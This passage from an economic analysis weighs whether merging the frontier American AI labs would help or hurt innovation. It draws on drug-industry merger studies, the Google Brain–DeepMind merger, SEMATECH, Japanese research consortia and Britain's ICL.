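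Overlapping technology helped research in Bena and Li's study but hurt it in the drug industry. This is probably because overlap makes it easier for researchers to build on each other's work but also makes their projects more likely to compete. The second effect was probably stronger in the drug mergers because the companies sold rival products in concentrated markets.

Mergers across national borders also tend to increase innovation, perhaps because the merged company can sell each new product in more countries. In *Cross-Border M&As and Innovative Activity of Acquiring and Target Firms*, Stiebale found that innovation rose considerably in the merged company as a whole. The increase was mainly among inventors in the buyer's country, while innovation in the target's country tended to fall. The companies seem to have moved research to where it was more productive. The American AI labs already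 sell worldwide, so a merger would give them few new customers to spread research costs across.

The hard-disk industry, which consolidated from five firms to three, is the closest example of a whole industry combining. A 2021 study by Bennato and colleagues, also reviewed by Haucap and Stiebale, found that innovation rose after the consolidation. Research spending, patents and new products increased at some of the merging firms, but the evidence for others was mixed. In a separate study of the industry, Igami and Uetake estimated that the incentive to innovate rises steeply with the first few competitors and then levels off. They concluded that regulators should block mergers once three or fewer firms remain.

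If AI resembles hard disks, mergers could perhaps reduce the five labs to three without harm, but merging all five would go well past the point where Igami and Uetake expect damage. The hard-disk industry was mature, though, and each merger of frontier AI labs may remove more variety.

### Profits and the incentive to innovate

Weaker competition can reduce innovation even if no researcher leaves and every computer works, as in the model by Federico, Langus and Valletti described earlier.

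Suppose a better coding model would bring a lab $10 billion in revenue, of which $4 billion would come from a rival's customers. If developing the model costs $8 billion, an independent lab makes $2 billion. Once it has merged with the rival, the $4 billion is money the merged company already earns, so the new model brings in only $6 billion and loses money. (The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disincentive for monopolists in 1962.)

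Spillovers have the opposite effect. If the rival would save $3 billion by copying the new method, an independent lab would ignore that saving, but the merged company receives it. The model is then worth $9 billion to the merged company and is again worth developing. Labs that learn a lot from each other therefore have weaker incentives to do research before a merger and more to gain from one. Denicolò and Polo showed that the result also depends on whether the merged company can move its research money to the better laboratory.

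Philippe Aghion and colleagues proposed a more general theory in 2005, in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. Fiercer competition encourages firms that are level with each other to innovate, because staying level becomes less attractive and a firm that pulls ahead can charge more. But a firm that has fallen behind has less to gain from catching up if competition would then take away most of its profit.

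When competition is weak, firms in most of the model's industries are roughly level, so more competition encourages innovation. When it is strong, leaders are far ahead in most industries, and further competition discourages the firms behind them from innovating. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994.

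Frontier AI labs look level with each other, since a different lab has usually taken the lead within a couple of months. On this theory, their rivalry pushes them to innovate, and merging them would remove that pressure. It is less clear how the theory applies to companies that spend more than they earn and rely on investors who expect large profits later. If competition made those profits unlikely, investors might stop paying for research, and a merger could then help.

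Haucap and Stiebale note that later models produce shapes other than the upside-down U, including an upright U, and that most empirical studies find more innovation where there is more competition. In one of the later models, by Marshall and Parra, closing a research laboratory always reduces innovation in the industry, even though the remaining laboratories each spend more.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

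The closest case in AI is the merger of Google's two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google founded Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Brain worked more closely with Google's products, and its researchers helped invent the Transformer. DeepMind was more independent and was best known for long-term projects such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading players at the board game Go. By 2022 both labs were training large language models.

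Keeping DeepMind and Google Brain separate visibly hurt Google's research. Within a week of each other in spring 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla study and Google published PaLM, Brain's largest language model. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. By DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Google should have used that compute to train a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. PaLM was nearly four times that size and was trained on about a quarter of that text. Apparently DeepMind's finding had not reached Brain in time to change the design, although both laboratories had the same owner.

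OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the two laboratories soon began to work together on a model called Gemini. On 20 April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that they would merge into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Pichai said combining their talent in one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research and became chief scientist, later recalled on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to fragment the company's resources. The separate efforts had divided Google's compute as well as its best people and ideas. Supporters of a national project make the same arguments.

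Google had an easier task than a merged national project would. Both laboratories already used its TPUs and its JAX software, and their staff held shares in the same company. But each had built its own tools for designing neural networks in JAX. In July 2023 Google DeepMind advised new projects to use Brain's tool, Flax, instead of DeepMind's own, Haiku. It kept maintaining Haiku for researchers who still depended on it.

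The reorganisation also took longer than the announcement suggested. In April 2024 Google moved more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind, and that October it added the team behind the Gemini app. DeepMind had spent years trying to gain more independence from Google, but the merger tied it more closely to the company. In June 2024 Bloomberg reported that some researchers were frustrated at having to follow a plan set from above. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Many of Brain's best-known researchers, including most of the Transformer's inventors, had also left, but mostly before the merger.

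The first results were respectable but not spectacular. Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, eight months after the merger and nearly nine after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reported that the largest version, Ultra, scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 86.4 percent for GPT-4. But Google had let Ultra make 32 attempts at each question. When both models answered the same way, with five worked examples, Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4. Ultra was not available to customers until February 2024.

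Google's position then improved. Also in February 2024, it introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which roughly matched Ultra with less compute and could process up to a million tokens at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro led a popular ranking based on users' preferences in March 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, led most common benchmarks, and Sam Altman responded by declaring a "code red" at OpenAI. By September 2026, however, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead again in broad comparisons.

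Several things besides the merger could help explain how Google DeepMind went from a late imitation of GPT-4 to the lead in two years. By Epoch AI's estimates, its compute nearly quadrupled during 2025 alone. Google also brought back Noam Shazeer in 2024, and Gemini's later versions used reasoning methods that OpenAI had shown to work. Google's managers, frightened by ChatGPT, had also given language models priority, which they could have done without merging the two laboratories.

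The merger's expected effect is also small compared with everything else that happened. If the two laboratories had equal compute, combining it would have saved about three months by the earlier estimate, but Gemini 3 came out 31 months after the merger. Nobody can identify a three-month gain over that period without knowing what two separate laboratories would have done. Critics who blame the merger for Gemini's slow start have the same problem, because the laboratories might have done worse apart.

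The case shows that a merger of leading AI laboratories need not be a disaster. Google DeepMind produced a competitive model within a year, its researchers won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, and it continued research in fields such as mathematics and weather forecasting. PaLM's design suggests that separate laboratories make avoidable mistakes. But Google still faced strong rivals after the merger, which gave it a reason to hurry and some of the ideas it used.

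### From two companies to five labs

The incentive theories apply least well to a merger ordered by a state, because in them companies choose how much to spend on research according to expected profit, while Congress would set a government project's budget for its own reasons. The effects on staff do not depend on profit in the same way, since researchers would still change managers, tools and colleagues. Seru's explanation for the loss of novelty would also still apply if leaders in Washington moved chips between teams whose work they did not fully understand.

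Most of the staff in a merged AI project would also be in the position of an acquired company's employees. In a typical drug deal, a large company buys a smaller one, and the larger company's researchers carry on much as before. But if five AI labs with equal numbers of researchers merged and one took charge, four-fifths of the researchers would have to adapt.

We can use the drug evidence to estimate roughly how much departures and lost productivity would slow progress. Suppose that 15 percent of the researchers from those four labs leave, in line with the extra departures that Ornaghi and Cassi found, and that those who remain produce 23 percent less. The project would then have about 72 percent of the research labour it started with. In the growth model used earlier, whose exponents are guesses, algorithms would improve about 8 percent more slowly than if nobody had left or lost productivity,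 or 15 percent more slowly if people rather than chips limit research. If all those who stay do as well as the drug inventors who worked with the buyer's staff, progress would be only 3 or 4 percent slower.

A state-ordered merger could raise or lower the number of departures. Kim's explanation suggests that more people would leave, because nobody would have chosen the new employer. But more might stay because they would have fewer alternatives. Drug inventors who dislike a takeover can go to a competitor, while a merger of all five labs would leave American researchers with only small companies, universities and foreign labs. However, the industry keeps some of a drug inventor's work when she moves to a competitor, whereas an AI researcher who could not find another lab with enough chips might stop doing frontier research altogether.

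The losses matter more for AI because of timing. The drug studies follow companies for three to five years after a merger, and some of the gains economists find elsewhere appear only in the long run. A government that merged the labs to win a race in the next two or three years would face all the disruption in that period and perhaps see few of the gains.

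## What happened when governments pooled rival chip and computer makers?

Governments have also brought rival companies together to catch up with a foreign competitor. This is closer to what supporters of a merged AI project have in mind than drug companies merging for profit. In 1987 the US Defense Department helped 14 American chip makers set up SEMATECH, a consortium for joint research on manufacturing. Its members stayed independent and pooled only a small part of their research. Britain's government had gone much further in 1968, when it pushed the country's main computer makers into a single company, International Computers Limited (ICL).

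### Why the chip makers joined forces

Japanese chip makers rapidly took market share from American ones in the early 1980s, and many people in both countries gave some of the credit to the VLSI project, a Japanese research consortium of the late 1970s. Flamm and Wang write in *SEMATECH Revisited* that a 1987 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, treated the decline of the American industry as a possible threat to national security. The military did not want to depend on foreign factories for its chips.

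Under a law Congress had already passed in 1984, companies that registered a joint research venture with the Justice Department no longer risked triple damages in private antitrust suits. American firms formed 575 such ventures between 1985 and 1994, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*. Congress extended the protection to joint production in 1993, but hardly any companies used the extension.

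SEMATECH's founders, which included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola and AT&T, made up about 75 percent of the American chip industry, according to an account by its former chairman William Spencer, published by the National Academies. Only American-owned companies could join. The Defense Department paid just under half of the budget of about $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a company with $50 million in sales paid 2 percent and one with $3 billion paid half a percent. Small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

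About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were engineers lent by its member companies to work at its site in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months. The consortium could not design or sell chips, and it did not limit the members' own research. Before joining, the members spent about 10 percent of their sales on research, and most of them contributed no more than a tenth of that amount to the consortium.

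Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Intel, came out of retirement to run the consortium. Larry Browning, who led a 1995 study of it, told MIT Technology Review in 2011 that Noyce's egalitarian style at first caused some chaos among the managers but kept bureaucracy down.

### From shared recipes to better suppliers

The original plan was to run a pilot factory where the members would improve their manufacturing methods together. One early goal was to narrow the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns so that more circuits would fit.

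A modern chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and each company has its own recipes for them. The recipes largely determine how many of the finished chips work, and therefore what each working chip costs. They were the most valuable knowledge that SEMATECH's members could have pooled, but the members would not share them because they still competed to sell chips. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, concluded that the consortium's original aims proved hard to achieve, and that it turned instead to general technology and the companies that made manufacturing equipment.

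Members had less to fear from this work because they all bought their machines for printing, etching and coating silicon from outside suppliers. A more reliable machine helped each of them without revealing anyone's manufacturing methods. SEMATECH spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989 but about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. The suppliers formed an organisation to work with SEMATECH, and that organisation had a seat on the consortium's board.

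At first the members tried to keep the benefits for themselves. Suppliers who developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to order new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had given up developing processes for more advanced chips, the most ambitious part of its plan, and was handing money to equipment companies instead.

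The consortium also took a long time to find a useful role. By 1990, critics were complaining that it had achieved too little, and it did not adopt a new long-range plan until 1992, five years after its founding.

### Did the members stop repeating each other's research?

In theory, a consortium may raise its members' research spending by committing them to projects that benefit the whole industry, which no company would pay for alone. It may also lower their spending by letting them share results, so that each can spend less for the same knowledge. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to find out which effect was larger.

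They collected the accounts of 71 American companies that their database classed as semiconductor firms, for the years 1970 to 1993. Six of the companies had been members of SEMATECH. After 1988, the average member's research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, while the average for the other companies rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. This simple comparison could mislead, because many new companies that did a lot of research had entered the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated an equation of the form

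research / sales = a × membership + b × last year's research / sales + company, year and age effects

The company effects remove lasting differences between firms, and the year effects remove booms and slumps that hit the whole industry. The age effects allow for young companies that do research before they have much to sell. Estimates of the coefficient a, which measures the effect of membership, ranged from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points.

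Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as a typical value and applied it to 1991, when the six members spent $2.2 billion on research, including their dues. Without SEMATECH they would have spent about $2.5 billion, so membership reduced their spending by $300 million, or 12 percent. Across all 71 companies, the reduction was about 9 percent.

This fits the sharing of results much better than a commitment to extra research, which should have raised spending by up to 1 percent of sales. Members' profits also rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with those of other companies, but this is only weak evidence of sharing because the rise is several times larger than the research savings could explain.

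We can use these figures to estimate how much of the joint research replaced the members' own. Six members paid at most $90 million in dues, so spending in their own laboratories fell by at most $390 million, or $65 million each. SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million. A member that would otherwise have done all of the joint research itself would have saved that full amount, so at most about a third of the work replaced research at a typical member. Taxpayers also paid for some of the savings, since the Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year.

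If AI labs saved the same 12 percent and put it back into research, they could do about 14 percent more distinct work. With the earlier growth model's guessed exponents, algorithmic progress would at first be about 7 percent faster, or 4 percent if we deduct the whole subsidy from the saving. A full merger could save more, because it would pool far more than a tenth of the labs' research.

### How firm is the estimate?

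Irwin and Klenow could compare SEMATECH's members only with non-members. If non-members increased their research for fear of falling behind, the method would count this as a saving by the members. The method also measures how much companies spent, not how fast they advanced. Their productivity figures varied too much from year to year to show any effect.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that the authors had swapped two sets of estimates in a table and that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. They also say that one coefficient, printed as −1.04, should have been −0.0104. The two values differ by a factor of exactly 100, so one of the two teams may have confused percentages with fractions.

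They then ran the calculation again for more carefully chosen groups of companies and extended the data to 1998.

| Companies compared | Effect of membership, counting companies equally | Effect, giving larger companies more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of many kinds of chip, to 1993 | −0.2 points | −1.3 points |
| The same plus specialised chip makers, to 1993 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| The same plus firms that only design chips, to 1993 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
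| Makers of many kinds of chip, to 1998 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| The same plus specialised chip makers, to 1998 | −4.0 | −2.3 |

The estimates in the middle column are all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those in the last column all show a fall in research spending, and all but the first are statistically significant. But Flamm and Wang found no significant effect when they used another method, designed to avoid a bias that comes from including the previous year's spending. They concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

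They also dispute what a fall would prove, since sharing can lead to more research as well as less. Suppose two companies each want to develop a product that would earn $80 million. Each needs $60 million of preliminary work, which they could share, and then $30 million of work on its own product. Alone, each company would spend $90 million and lose $10 million, so neither would start. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, each spends $60 million and makes $20 million, so both go ahead with research that neither would have done alone. Something similar could happen in AI if several labs wanted to try an unusual kind of model but none would pay alone for the tools to train it.

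### Was it worth the money?

Other evidence on SEMATECH's value comes mostly from its members. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed by 1992 that better yields and more efficient production had saved it $200 million to $300 million. The consortium was less than five years old, so by this estimate Intel had saved more than twice what it had paid. Executives from member companies told government auditors that the most useful research concerned equipment performance, factory design and defect control. Several thought the technology spread most easily through personal contact, and praised the system of lending engineers.

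Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, more systematically calculated SEMATECH members' rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. The sample therefore left out unfinished projects. They did not try to measure the effect on members' own research or the benefits to anyone else. An unpublished thesis by John Horrigan, described by Flamm and Wang, found that the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, rose after SEMATECH announced technical results. The effect on companies that only made chips, including Intel, was small. There were some signs that non-members gained too.

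The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they contributed more after federal funding ended, by mutual agreement, in fiscal 1996. By then they were also working with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers. The consortium had been founded to beat foreign chip makers but found that it shared many of their needs, and in 1999 it became International SEMATECH, with five foreign companies among its 13 members.

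American chip makers recovered during SEMATECH's early years, but SEMATECH probably deserves only a small part of the credit. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition. The market moved from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, towards microprocessors, where Intel led. The industry's profits started to recover in 1988, within about a year of SEMATECH's founding, which was too early for its research to have reached many factories.

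None of this shows directly whether pooling made technology advance faster. SEMATECH's 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology, and in the second half of the 1990s the industry did speed up, from a new generation about every three years to one about every two. SEMATECH helped to organise the shared roadmaps that chip makers and suppliers used to see what machines the next generation would need, and when. But the companies were also competing to reach the next generation first. A speaker at a National Academies symposium credited SEMATECH with these roadmaps and with industry-wide testing of tools, but said it had not weakened competition among its members.

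### Which consortia worked in Japan?

Japan's VLSI project, which frightened the Americans and became the model for SEMATECH, ran from 1976 to 1980. The Japanese government paid about two-fifths of the cost, and Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory on problems all five companies shared, such as printing fine patterns with electron beams and growing better silicon crystals. The companies did most of the work in their own facilities and designed their own chips. They remained rivals and shared mainly the tools and materials they all needed.

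One successful consortium does not show that consortia work in general. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, after the VLSI project had ended. Officials at the Japanese patent office identified the kinds of patents that matched each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' applications for these patents before, during and after the project, and compared them with applications from similar companies that did not take part.

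Patenting in the chosen fields rose among both members and non-members, which suggests that the government tended to pick fields that were already growing. Members did only about 5 percent better than non-members in the most careful comparison, which used U.S. patents as a sign of higher quality.

Some consortia did much better than others. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored the similarity of two companies' technology from 0 to 1, based on the fields in which they held patents. They measured commercial rivalry by the share of a company's markets in which it competed with its partners. Their estimates imply that a consortium one standard deviation above average in similarity raised its members' American patents by about 14 percent more than an average one. With rivalry one standard deviation above average, the gain was about 8 percent smaller. In their strictest test, the benefit of similar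 technology remained, but the harm from rivalry became too uncertain to confirm.

A focus on basic research made the largest difference. Consortia whose research was one standard deviation more basic than average did better by a third or more. This result comes from a smaller number of projects, those whose managers had answered a survey. Running a consortium more centrally had no clear benefit. Budget size also mattered little, although Branstetter and Sakakibara had only rough figures for how companies divided the money.

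AI labs would be an extreme case on both main measures, since they use very similar technology to sell very similar products. If they scored 0.9 for similarity and 0.75 for rivalry, compared with averages of 0.47 and 0.17 in Japan, the same estimates imply that the benefit of greater similarity would almost exactly offset the harm from greater rivalry. A consortium of AI labs would then do about as well as an ordinary Japanese one. These scores are guesses, but they illustrate why technical similarity alone does not make the labs good partners. A full merger would be different because it would remove the commercial rivalry, along with any pressure to innovate that came from it.

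The Japanese companies also protected their own interests in ways that a merged project might not prevent. When they thought a technology would sell well, they often ran a parallel programme in their own laboratories, so joint research did not end duplication. Until 1990, many patents from joint work belonged to the consortium instead of the company whose researchers made the discovery. Members' advantage in patenting levelled off towards the end of a typical consortium and grew again afterwards. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until they could own them. AI researchers might do the same in a temporary national project if they expected to return to competing companies.

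### ICL, a full merger

The creation of International Computers Limited (ICL) is a better guide to what happens when a government combines whole companies. Tony Benn, Britain's minister of technology, wanted a national computer maker that could compete with IBM. ICL was formed in 1968 when International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) combined with the computer business of English Electric, and the government took 10.5 percent of the shares, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*. Both companies were products of earlier mergers. In 1963, according to *A Brief History of ICL*, ICT had "probably the most incompatible range of computer products possible to imagine".

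ICL inherited two main lines of large computers. ICT's 1900 series used 24-bit words and six-bit characters, while English Electric's System 4 followed IBM's design and used eight-bit characters. Programs written for one line would not run on the other. If ICL had dropped either line, its customers would have had to convert programs they had spent years writing, and many might have bought from IBM instead.

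The commercial and political arguments also conflicted. English Electric had full order books, while ICT was struggling but had twice as many employees, according to BCS's *ICL a British flagship*. ICL almost phased out the 1900 series but kept it because of political pressure under the Labour government.

ICL decided to replace both lines with a new one, at first called the New Range and later the 2900 series. It also had to keep improving the old machines so that it had something competitive to sell in the meantime. Pasquali recalls in *ICT 1900 competitive position* that in 1974 ICL was delivering advanced models of the 1900 series and had just introduced a small new computer compatible with them, while other teams were still developing the three largest models of the New Range. For several years after a merger meant to combine the companies' efforts, ICL had more product lines to pay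 for than before.

The government helped pay for the new computers. In 1975 a minister told Parliament that a £40 million support programme, covering the four years to September 1976, was mainly for them (Hansard, 1975). ICL launched the 2900 series in 1975, about seven years after the merger. By then IBM had replaced the computers that ICL was created to compete with.

The new range worked technically. It could run programs written for the 1900 series, and British government departments used its operating system for decades. But ICL depended heavily on public-sector customers, and in 1981 the government had to guarantee £200 million of its loans. That year ICL also turned to the Japanese company Fujitsu for cheaper chip technology, according to the Archives of IT. The telecommunications company STC bought ICL in 1984, and Fujitsu later took it over, although the merger that created ICL was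 meant to give Britain an independent computer industry.

Overstaffing was another problem. Michael Ludlam, who joined ICL when it was formed, remembered it as having "more people than jobs", according to *ICL*, a short history of the company. Governments that merge companies to protect an industry often find it hard to cut the jobs the merger made unnecessary.

ICL might still have done better than its parts would have alone. IBM was so much larger that separate British companies could easily have disappeared in the 1970s, and nobody can know how long English Electric's IBM-compatible machines would have kept selling. The merger cannot explain all of ICL's decline, but it did not quickly produce a common product.

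### Which features match frontier AI?

A merged AI project would pool as much as ICL did, for security reasons like those behind SEMATECH, but it would start from a different position than either.

| | SEMATECH | ICL | Merged AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies pooled | About a tenth of most members' research, or less | Everything | Everything |
| Position at the start | Losing ground to Japan | Far behind IBM | Ahead of China |
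| Customers' cost of switching products | Varied by chip | Very high | Usually low |
| Main rivals afterwards | Each other and foreign firms | IBM | Chinese and smaller labs |
| Time needed to settle down | About five years to a new long-range plan | About seven years to a common range | Unknown |

Starting position matters because research is easier to coordinate when someone else has already shown what is possible. The VLSI project and ICL were trying to catch up with IBM. SEMATECH could give its engineers a target measured in microns and tell suppliers roughly what machines to build. American AI labs are at the frontier and do not know which training methods will matter in three years. They could agree on a roadmap for chips and electricity much more easily than on one for algorithms.

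SEMATECH's history can also support the case for a merger. Its members refused to share their recipes because they were competitors, and a merged project would remove that reason. The AI labs' equivalent is their hidden knowledge of things like data mixtures and failed experiments. If this knowledge is the main benefit of pooling, a consortium like SEMATECH would probably not obtain it.

ICL's experience is a warning about the drawbacks of merging, but AI labs should find it easier than ICL did to move customers off overlapping products. A company that uses Claude can often switch to another model by changing some of its software and testing the results, whereas ICL's customers might have had to convert years of programs written for one kind of machine. A merged project could therefore drop overlapping products within months. Combining the labs' internal training software would be harder.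 If the project built a new system, as ICL did, and this took even two years, the delay would be several times the five or six months that pooling chips might save.

Political pressure could also affect which systems the project kept. ICL kept the 1900 series partly because ministers cared about the company that made it. Members of Congress might likewise defend a laboratory, data centre or chip supplier in their own state, even after the project's engineers had decided to do without it.

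A consortium would avoid most of these problems but would have less to offer. Just as the chip makers all needed better machines, the AI labs all need more reliable chips, faster links between data centres and protection against spies. However, the tool makers that SEMATECH helped were often small and short of money, while Nvidia can pay for its own research and already has good reason to improve its chips. Google designs its own chips and would not want to help OpenAI buy better ones. Security may be a more promising subject for joint work, because a lab loses little by telling its rivals how to prevent theft.
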